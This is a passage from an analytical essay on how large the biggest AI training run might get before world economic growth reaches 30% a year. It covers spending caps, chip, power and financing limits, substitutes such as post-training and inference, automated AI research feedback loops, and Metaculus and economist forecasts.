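Cotra's forecast assumed that spending on one training run would level off at about 1% of US GDP, based on a judgment about how far people would cooperate. Companies are becoming more international, but Cotra thought coordination would still be weaker across the whole world than within a nation-sized group, and so would have chosen a smaller percentage if using gross world product (GWP). Using national GDP also allows comparison with more historical projects.

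Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, use the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as reference points. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year. NASA's budget reached 0.8% of GDP at the height of the Apollo programme.

| Money spent on one run | Amount | FLOP at 10¹⁸ per dollar |
|---|---|---|
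| Largest known run of 2026 | $1 billion | 10²⁷ |
| OpenAI's whole compute budget for 2026 | $50 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Manhattan Project's peak share of US GDP | $122 billion | 10²⁹ |
| NASA's peak share of US GDP | $244 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Cotra's cap, 1% of US GDP | $320 billion | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| 1% of GWP | $1.2 trillion | 10³⁰ |
| GATE's optimal AI investment for 2025 | $25 trillion | 2.5 × 10³¹ |

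AI investment worldwide is already about four times what the Apollo share would come to today. But that investment is spread across many companies, which use most of their chips to serve customers and run experiments. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each had a single government directing the work towards a single goal.

Cotra suggested that a better cap would start from the profit a company could expect from a transformative model. Such a model could be worth far more than 1% of GDP, but Cotra expected companies to spend too little rather than too much, because they might not be able to raise the money.

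### Growth in training compute at the cap

If spending on the largest run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year from about $1 billion, it will reach 1% of US GDP around 2031 and 1% of GWP about a year later. From then on, the compute of the largest affordable run can grow only as fast as the economy and chip performance per dollar combined. With 3% economic growth and chips improving by 30% a year, that is about 1.34-fold a year (1.03 × 1.3).

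| World growth | Yearly improvement in chips per dollar | Yearly growth of the largest affordable run | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30% | 1.34-fold | 7.9 years |
| 3% | 49% | 1.53-fold | 5.4 years |
| 30% | 30% | 1.69-fold | 4.4 years |
| 30% | 49% | 1.94-fold | 3.5 years |

The largest training run now grows tenfold every 1.4 years. Five years of 30% annual economic growth would make the largest affordable run only about three times as large as five years of 3% growth would, so a transformative growth rate would not restore anything like the present pace.

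### Have the leading developers run out of room?

In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Josh You of Epoch AI argues that growth in compute could slow before spending on any single run reaches such a cap. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the industry has by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Together they had about 15–20% of working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, they will have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

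Investment in AI hardware would then have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth. Josh You starts from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 and concludes that such increases would be feasible only if AI sharply accelerated economic growth.

If chips keep improving by 49% a year, quadrupling compute each year requires investment to grow 2.7-fold a year, to $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.4% in 2027 (The Straits Times, *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*, 2026), which would add about $4 trillion of output. On this path, the increase in AI investment would take up about a year's growth in 2029 and nearly three years' growth in 2030, when people would have to consume less or invest less in everything else.

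The IMF also doesn't expect AI to add that much output soon. Its October 2026 report includes a scenario in which AI investment earns high returns and raises productivity early. In that scenario, world output in 2029 is only 0.6% higher than in the main forecast, according to *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 中国证券报. That is about $0.7 trillion, less than the world already invests in AI each year.

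More recent figures suggest that the room for developers to outgrow the world's stock of chips could run out sooner. The computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI sees possible signs of a further slowdown, though they may only reflect a lull between chip generations. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year while OpenAI and Anthropic keep quadrupling theirs, their share rises from 20% to 80% in about three years instead of five. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division also want more chips. By Epoch's central estimates, the five developers together had 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation.

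However, the argument applies to all the computing that developers do, and the largest training run is a small part of that. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months, roughly sixteen times the largest run of 2026. A developer whose total compute grew only 2.5-fold a year could keep its largest run growing fivefold a year for four more years by giving it a larger share of the total each year. This would take chips from paying customers and from the experiments that make large runs succeed, so few companies would go that far. Still, the largest run could keep growing quickly for some time after growth in developers' total compute had slowed.

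### Raising the money

Developers have so far raised much more money than they earn. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a $50 billion programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Investors lent $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which profits from the sale of those chips, guarantees $30 billion of the loan. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unguaranteed part, which is repaid last, pays 8.5%. Builders of five data centres borrowed another $15.2 billion, and Google promised to cover part of the losses if the rent stops. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

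The Information, by contrast, describes capital as the main bottleneck. It cites Nvidia's Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and McKinsey's projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. The total investment would approach $7 trillion. Spread over four years, that is about 1.5% of GWP a year, which is a heavy burden for investors but doesn't require an economic transformation.

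Investors were already becoming uneasy in late 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that these four companies and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more in their latest quarter than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered its spending from its own cash. In a Bank of America survey that PYMNTS cites, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI investors to announce a cut within six months.

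Anthropic's loans are good evidence that a developer can finance its next step, even one that costs several times its annual revenue, but much weaker evidence about a path to $19 trillion a year. The whole programme is about 5% of one year's AI investment, and it relied on guarantees from Broadcom and Google, which could not guarantee loans hundreds of times larger.

### Physical limits

The available power, chips and data limit the size of a training run, however large the budget. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each would allow by 2030. It assumed that runs last two to nine months and that one company can secure about 10–40% of the available chips and power.

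| Limit | What might be available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computation | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

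The last limit is that training steps must run in sequence. A model has to process one batch of data and update its parameters before it starts the next, and each step takes a minimum time however many chips share the work. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. A very large run therefore needs more steps than fit into the time available, unless engineers find ways to connect chips faster or train with larger batches.

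Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chip production. If the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. That is three times Epoch's estimate but still within its ranges for chips, data and power across several sites.

The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would grow from about one gigawatt now to five gigawatts, the top of the 2024 range for a single site, in late 2028. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity for one site has grown faster, doubling every seven months. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. In nine months it could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than ten times the largest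 known run. Meta expects 3.7 million H100-equivalents at its Hyperion site by January 2028, enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the same time. Lee expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be able to repeat GPT-4's training more than 225 times a month by the end of 2027, or about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP over nine months.

Chip supply remains tight. The 2024 study named high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, as the main constraints on production. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* confirms that these two, rather than the processors themselves, limited output in 2025. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026 and that its customers were still asking for more.

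A government could reach the same scale sooner by pooling the country's chips. Berg and Ho calculate that an American project with Apollo's share of GDP could complete a run of about 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. Pooling all the Nvidia chips that American buyers would own by then gives about 27 million H100-equivalents and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They estimate that this would take 7.4 gigawatts, which looks too low. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At that ratio, 27 million would need about 30 gigawatts, or 15 if chips became 40% more efficient each year for two years. Berg and Ho scale power use down to 40% because training uses only 40% of a chip's peak speed, but a chip still draws a good deal of power while waiting for data.

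### What could be paid for before growth accelerates

The table gives the first year the largest run, helped by better algorithms, would meet each estimated requirement if world growth stayed at 3%. Under the table's assumptions, the run grows fivefold a year from 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 until it costs 1% of GWP, and 1.34-fold a year after that.

| Requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year |
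|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ (lifetime anchor) | 2026 | 2025 |
| 3 × 10²⁹ (Kokotajlo) | 2028 | 2026 |
| 10³¹ (short horizon) | 2030 | 2027 |
| 3 × 10³⁴ (medium horizon) | 2041 | 2031 |
| 10³⁶ (Davidson) | 2048 | 2033 |
| 10³⁸ (long horizon) | 2056 | 2037 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 2069 | 2042 |

A single training run is unlikely to receive a full 1% of GWP while total AI investment is about that size. A run that used a quarter of the world's AI chips for nine months would cost about a fifth as much. Capping spending at that level would delay the dates after 2031 by one to three years.

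An economy growing at 3% could therefore pay for any requirement up to the short-horizon median by about 2030, at either rate of algorithmic progress. The medium-horizon median and Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP become affordable in the early 2030s if algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, but only in the 2040s if they improve as slowly as Cotra assumed. The cap matters most in the slow case, where the largest run would meet the 10³⁶ requirement in 2036 without it, instead of 2048.

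The dates in the last two rows are much less reliable. They require chips to keep improving by 30% a year for between one and four decades. In the fast column, they also require algorithms to improve by more than five orders of magnitude beyond 2023, which is the middle value for the total possible gain in Epoch's interactive model. If either kind of progress stops early, an economy growing at 3% could not pay for these training runs this century, and weaker AI would have to raise output first.

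On the same path, the largest affordable run reaches 10³⁰ physical FLOP in 2030, 10³¹ in 2033 and 10³² only in 2041, regardless of algorithmic progress. Faster economic growth would make a real difference only for runs of 10³² FLOP or more, and even then higher output alone would help slowly. If world growth jumped to 30% in 2031 and algorithms improved 1.3-fold a year, Davidson's 10³⁶ would become affordable in 2043 instead of 2048. Raising the largest affordable run a thousandfold through output alone would take 26 years of 30% growth.

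## Whether fast growth could come without a very large run

If world growth can pass 30% a year without a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP or more, it matters much less when an economy growing at 3% a year could pay for one. One workable alternative would refute the claim that such a run is necessary. Developers could improve their algorithms, let models run longer on each problem, combine many smaller models, or have AI take over AI research.

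### How GPT-5 got by with a smaller run

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the hundredfold increases in training compute of earlier generations. But Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. GPT-5 was still better than GPT-4.5 at coding, search and many other tasks.

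The saving came from post-training, in which developers refine a model after pretraining it on text. Most language models had used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In late 2024, new methods of training models to reason made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training would give the same performance after only $20 million of pretraining.

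Developers can make this saving only once, because it depends on post-training being a small share of total compute. When post-training is 1% of the total, multiplying it by ten makes the whole run only 9% larger. But by one estimate post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would match pretraining in eight months. After that, more post-training means a much larger run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, about what the old trend implied for GPT-5.

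GPT-5 is a clear case of a better model from a smaller run. But it reduced training compute about tenfold, whereas Metaculus forecasters expect a run thousands of times larger than any so far.

### Better algorithms with fixed training compute

Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software accounts for 46% of the recent growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. More training compute accounts for the rest. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so with no growth in training compute it would have doubled about every 285 days. On these figures, if training runs stopped growing, the horizon would still rise from 17 hours in April 2026 to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, but in 2031 instead of 2028.

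This assumes that algorithms would have improved just as fast without larger runs. Most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured appear only at large scale. Tadepalli calculates from their results that the improvements independent of scale raised efficiency only about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 9% a year.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example of how algorithms might depend on scale:

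capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² unless the training run is larger. If AI worked like this, a very large run could be necessary.

However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that algorithms may work better in large runs because researchers knew that runs were growing and looked for methods to suit them. If training compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size. Past progress is weak evidence of how many such methods exist.

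### Longer thinking in place of a larger run

GATE assumes that a model can make up for less training by using more inference compute on each task. Cunningham and colleagues give figures that imply an exchange rate between training and inference compute, using points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

One estimate, based partly on a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, is that one more point is equivalent to a 16–35% increase in inference compute. A tenfold larger training run adds about 15 points. To get the same work from a model with a tenth of the training compute, a user would therefore need between 9 and 90 times as much inference compute. These figures are rough because they combine separate studies of different tasks and older models.

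Suppose an AI worker needs a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP, but the developer has one trained with 10²⁸. Making up the difference takes 90 to 8,000 times as much inference compute. If the larger model would use 3 × 10²² FLOP per worker per year, the figure for a human brain, the smaller one would use at least 2.7 × 10²⁴. At that minimum, running about 370,000 AI workers for a year would use as much extra compute as the larger training run. If the smaller model needed 8,000 times as much inference compute, about 4,000 workers would use that much.

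A developer who needed only a few thousand AI researchers might therefore skip the large run. Transforming the world economy would take many millions of AI workers, and at that scale the large run would save compute overall, so developers would probably do it even if a smaller model could do the same work.

This substitution also has a limit. Under GATE's 316-fold cap, matching a 10³⁰ FLOP training run would still require one of at least 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

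### Many models and many experiments

Developers can run as many copies of a small model as their chips allow. More copies can do more of the work the model is already capable of, but they may not add new abilities. Tadepalli points out that the usual way of modelling research implies that enough first-year computing students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models.

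Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more varied.

Specialised models could cover more tasks without any one of them being very large. If a thousand models trained with 10²⁷ FLOP each did most of the economy's work, their total training compute would be 10³⁰ FLOP. The Metaculus question would be judged on the largest single run, which would still be only 10²⁷ FLOP. The amount of compute saved by specialisation is unknown, and some jobs require a worker who can combine several fields.

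AI companies already spread most of their research compute over many runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to final runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The share for final runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies.

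These are shares of spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments probably make up a smaller share of FLOP than of spending. Even so, an AI that took 10³⁰ FLOP to develop might not need a single run near that size. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, all the final runs together would take about 10²⁹ FLOP.

### When AI does the research

The strongest argument that fast growth would not require a very large training run is that AI could take over AI research. Better software would let the same chips run more AI systems doing research, which would then improve the software further. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the first systems able to do all AI research might create far more advanced ones within months, without new chips.

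Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Whether progress would speed up depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles.

If r is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much research as the last. The workforce is only twice as large, so the doubling takes twice as long. If r is 1, the research required and the workforce both double, and every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, each doubling takes only 1.41 times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers finish it in 71% of the time. In general, each doubling takes

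2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year and r is 2, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after about 3.4 years. With r at 0.5, the next three take two, four and eight years.

Researchers estimate r by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Tadepalli uses 0.92 for efficiency (about 2.5-fold growth a year) and 0.86 for research staff (about 2.4-fold), which gives an r of 1.07. The table compares this with estimates that Tadepalli collected from Ege Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The last column applies the formula above to each central estimate.

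| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range | Years to a thousandfold gain, if the first doubling takes one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.5 |

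Eth and Davidson give only a range, from 1 to 4. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it.

The faster algorithms improve, the higher r is. With Tadepalli's figure for research staff, efficiency gains of tenfold a year would put r at about 2.7. If we count only the efficiency gains that do not depend on scale, which are 9% a year, r would be about 0.1 and the feedback loop would fade almost at once.

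### Whether research would run short of compute

Most of these estimates measure research effort by the number of people. But researchers also need chips for their experiments, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that limits on compute or data may slow software progress.

The effect depends on how easily labour can replace compute in research, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies use about σ% more compute per researcher. Plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute if σ is above 1, but the scarce input limits progress if σ is below 1. With σ at 0.5 and compute accounting for half of research costs, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double the pace of research.

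Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from AI companies' responses to changing prices. Tadepalli reports estimates ranging from fixed proportions, where labour can't replace compute at all, to easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty they mention is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

An invented example shows how similar data can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth of its former level relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. Measured in FLOP, σ is ln 100 / ln 10, or 2. But suppose also that a useful experiment must use a fixed fraction of the largest run's compute, and that the largest run has grown 1,000-fold. Each useful experiment then costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the company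 runs a tenth as many per researcher. Measured in useful experiments, σ is ln 10 / ln 100, or 0.5.

Research also takes time, however many researchers there are. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Some steps in a training run must also wait for earlier ones.

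Trammell therefore caps effective research at the amount that the available tools can divide up and coordinate. If those tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual result for r still holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion comes later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says this has barely been studied.

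Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches a related conclusion by considering how long AI takes to produce an improved successor. Efficiency can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds of improvement finish before then. If the rounds took two years, one year, six months and so on, they would all finish within four years. But Ord thinks the length of a round is very unlikely to shrink to zero. If it stops shrinking and each round brings the same percentage gain, progress settles into exponential growth. That could still be very fast, since doubling every month is about 4,000-fold growth a year.

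The need for short rounds may also favour smaller runs. In nine months, SpaceX's Colossus 2 could complete either one run of 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP or nine one-month runs of about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP each. A developer relying on rapid improvement would have reason to choose the nine runs, unless the model needed the larger scale.

### When people still do part of the research

The formula for r assumes that AI does all AI research. Tadepalli models the earlier stage, when some tasks still need people. For progress to keep accelerating, efficiency must improve fast enough to expand the supply of AI researchers, and AI must also learn new research tasks fast enough that people don't become the bottleneck. Rapid progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other.

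The first condition is that r exceeds 1. The second also requires a return above 1. Tadepalli estimates from METR's tasks that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still do, which gives a return of 3.45.

When Tadepalli varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80%. Tadepalli does not treat the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out compute for training and experiments, so it cannot be used to determine whether AI would need a larger run to learn the remaining tasks.

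Cunningham and colleagues do include training compute, but hold it fixed. They find that AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (gain in research productivity per point) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research, which is similar to r, is estimated at about 1, and the last term is about 6.5. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%.

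Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using AI. That is about 9% a point, which is too low. A rate of 15% a point would have produced about a ninefold gain, and even the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate.

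Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger. Their conclusion depends on assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. They also cite an estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year, which would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold from the reported 9% a point to about 7%. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI says the share of its research compute running coding AI grew 100-fold in six months.

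### From faster research to faster world growth

Even a strong software feedback loop might leave GWP growing slowly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. The loop needs only the narrow abilities, so progress could accelerate in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, while AI remained much weaker at messier work. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years.

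If the broad abilities did improve, better software could raise output without new chips. The AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 could run about six million AI workers, if each needed as much computation as a human brain. Software that cut this requirement a thousandfold would let the same chips run six billion.

Davidson's sixfold gain in world output from unlimited AI workers using existing equipment would mean growth of almost 30% a year if spread over seven years, and about 9% if spread over twenty. Growth could therefore pass the threshold for a while with existing equipment, but only if firms adopted AI far faster than they adopted electricity. Sustaining that growth rate would require more robots, power plants and factories.

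Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the two processes together. Better technology speeds up research, and higher output pays for more investment. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the simplified version that Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths of the loops add up, and growth is explosive if the total exceeds 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 fades by itself, but economic loops with a combined strength of 0.4 raise the total to 1.1.

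In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. Bottleneck tasks do not prevent this if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti disagree with more optimistic forecasters mainly about how fast AI will take over those tasks.

The feedback loops most likely to sustain accelerating progress also produce more computing hardware. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop alone could do so, about 65% for improvements in chip technology, and 80% for expanding chip production. If acceleration comes from making more and better chips, developers will be able to carry out very large training runs whether or not growth depends on them.

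### When a very large run would be necessary

A run of 10³⁰ FLOP or more is necessary if AI cannot learn some essential tasks from smaller runs, even with much better algorithms, longer thinking and specialised training. The formula with min(A, T) describes how this could happen. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues make this dependence on scale plausible, but they used only small models and existing algorithms, rather than algorithms designed for a fixed amount of compute.

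If smaller models could do the same work at a higher running cost, a very large run would be likely but not necessary for fast growth. Developers would want the large run because it would save inference compute once millions of AI workers were in use. A cap on run size would then make AI labour more expensive and delay fast growth, perhaps by many years, without ruling it out.

Fast growth would not depend on the size of the largest training run if AI could improve itself through many small, quick runs, or if existing models were already good enough and growth was limited by a lack of robots, energy or permission to use the models. Even then, the largest run could exceed 10³⁰ FLOP before growth took off, because companies kept competing to build better models.

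Past data cannot easily separate these cases, because training runs, total compute, research staff and algorithms have all grown together. A developer could test this more directly by holding the size of its runs fixed for several years while continuing to fund research, and measuring how much its models improved at work outside programming and mathematics.

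## What forecasters and economists expect

Until a developer runs such a test, the only direct estimates of the largest training run before 30% growth come from forecasters' judgment, and very few people have offered one. The median on the Metaculus question was 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in July 2025, with seven forecasters. By June 2026 it was 5.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, with eight forecasters, and in July 2026 it was 1.9 × 10³⁰ FLOP, with nine.

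The median therefore rose 37-fold and then fell by two-thirds while the number of forecasters grew by two. News about AI may explain some of these changes, but in such a small group, one person changing their mind could also explain some of them. The forecasters are also very unsure. In June, the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 4.1 × 10²⁸ to 1.1 × 10³⁹ FLOP.

If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, it will reach the July median in the second half of 2030 and the June median in spring 2031. That pace is faster than Epoch AI thought likely in 2024, when it judged runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030. But an economy growing at 3% a year and spending 1% of its output on one run could not pay for 10³⁹ FLOP, the upper end of the June range, until the 2090s.

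The Metaculus forecast depends as much on timing as on how much compute AI needs, because the largest training run keeps growing while firms deploy a model that is already sufficient. Each year of delay multiplies the size of the largest run by five, or by about 1.34 once spending has reached 1% of world output.

### Whether the Metaculus answers fit together

Other forecasts on the site give a much later date for the growth itself. A November 2025 forecast listed beside Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) predicted that world output would first pass 130% of its earlier peak in October 2050. On the spending path above, the largest run by then would use about 10³³ FLOP, hundreds of times the medians for training compute. If runs somehow kept growing fivefold a year, the largest would use about 2 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

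The whole explanation may be that different people answered the two questions. Those forecasting compute can also ignore futures in which 30% growth never comes, which should make their expected dates earlier. Or they may think that training runs will stop growing soon after 2030. Whatever the reason, anyone who accepts the 2050 date should probably forecast a much larger number of FLOP.

The forecasts of what follows human-level AI are easier to reconcile. In Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, 69 forecasters gave a median of 3.35 years between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the first year of 25% growth. In Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), 171 forecasters put the chance of 30% growth within 15 years of such AI at 60%. These answers make more sense together if the 3.35 years describe only the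 futures in which rapid growth does come. If they covered every possible future, rapid growth would have a 50% chance of starting in the first three years or so but only about a 10% chance of starting in the next twelve, so it would have to start almost at once or not at all.

In October 2024 Metaculus also showed a forecast of 10.5% for average annual growth "five years after AGI", and a forecast of 3.43 years between AGI and 25% growth. The two are compatible, because three years of 3% growth followed by two years of 25% growth average about 11% a year.

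Forecasters have also estimated the chance of a gradual takeoff by Paul Christiano's test, which is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. In Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), they gave this a 57% chance in April 2025 and 56% in June 2026. They gave a 61% chance in a version with longer periods, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022).

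In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 40% chance that world output would double within some four-year period by 2050. The 56% chance of a gradual takeoff is consistent with this only if it assumes that very fast growth happens. Together, the two forecasts imply about a 22% chance of a gradual takeoff by 2050, an 18% chance of an abrupt one and a 60% chance of neither.

Forecasters usually improve by finding out where they were wrong, but that feedback is decades away for these two questions. The question about human-level AI resolves in 2100, and the compute question closes in 2200.

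### A forecast that has already met the facts

Forecasts of AI training budgets can be checked relatively soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making predictions and trying to persuade one another. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports their forecasts of spending on the largest AI training run. The median forecast for 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. The 90% ranges for annual growth in that spending after 2024 were 6–11% and 6–20%, respectively.

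Even at the experts' highest growth rate, spending would reach only about $86 million in 2026, while the largest known run of that year cost about $1 billion at current prices. The range Epoch AI gave in 2023, 34–91% a year, was also too low, since training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year.

The forecasters based their estimates on training costs that seemed to have been stuck near $10 million for several years, budget cuts at technology companies, and an apparent shortage of data. One team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. But GPT-4 took about eight times the training compute of PaLM, the largest known training run of that year.

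This error affects forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. When Hadshar put the tournament's figures into Epoch's model, the median date moved from 2036 to 2052 with the experts' inputs and to 2065 with the superforecasters'. Spending growth accounted for more of the difference than any other input.

Training budgets have grown far faster than forecasters expected, but world output is still growing at about 3% a year. This record gives much less reason to doubt the low odds they gave to very fast world growth than to doubt their budget forecasts.

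### Economists' forecasts of growth

Davidson looked for expert forecasts of growth to 2100 for his 2021 report. In the most thorough survey he found, the mean forecast for world output per person was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Every expert thought it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. Bell curves fitted to their answers imply a chance of explosive growth far below 1%.

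Davidson had three doubts about this survey. Few economists specialise in such long forecasts, and the respondents rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. They saw growth data for 1900–2000, but nothing about the earlier acceleration or AI. Nobody asked them about explosive growth or let them comment on outcomes they considered less than 10% likely.

A long-run average can also hide a short boom. If output per person grew by 2.1% a year for 75 years and by 30% a year for five, growth would average only 3.7% a year over the 80 years.

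A newer survey avoids some of these problems. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gathered forecasts for the United States between October 2025 and February 2026. Their sample included 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or in AI policy, and 38 superforecasters. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast growth in general and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030.

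Economists gave a 14% chance to the "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as able to do a task only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

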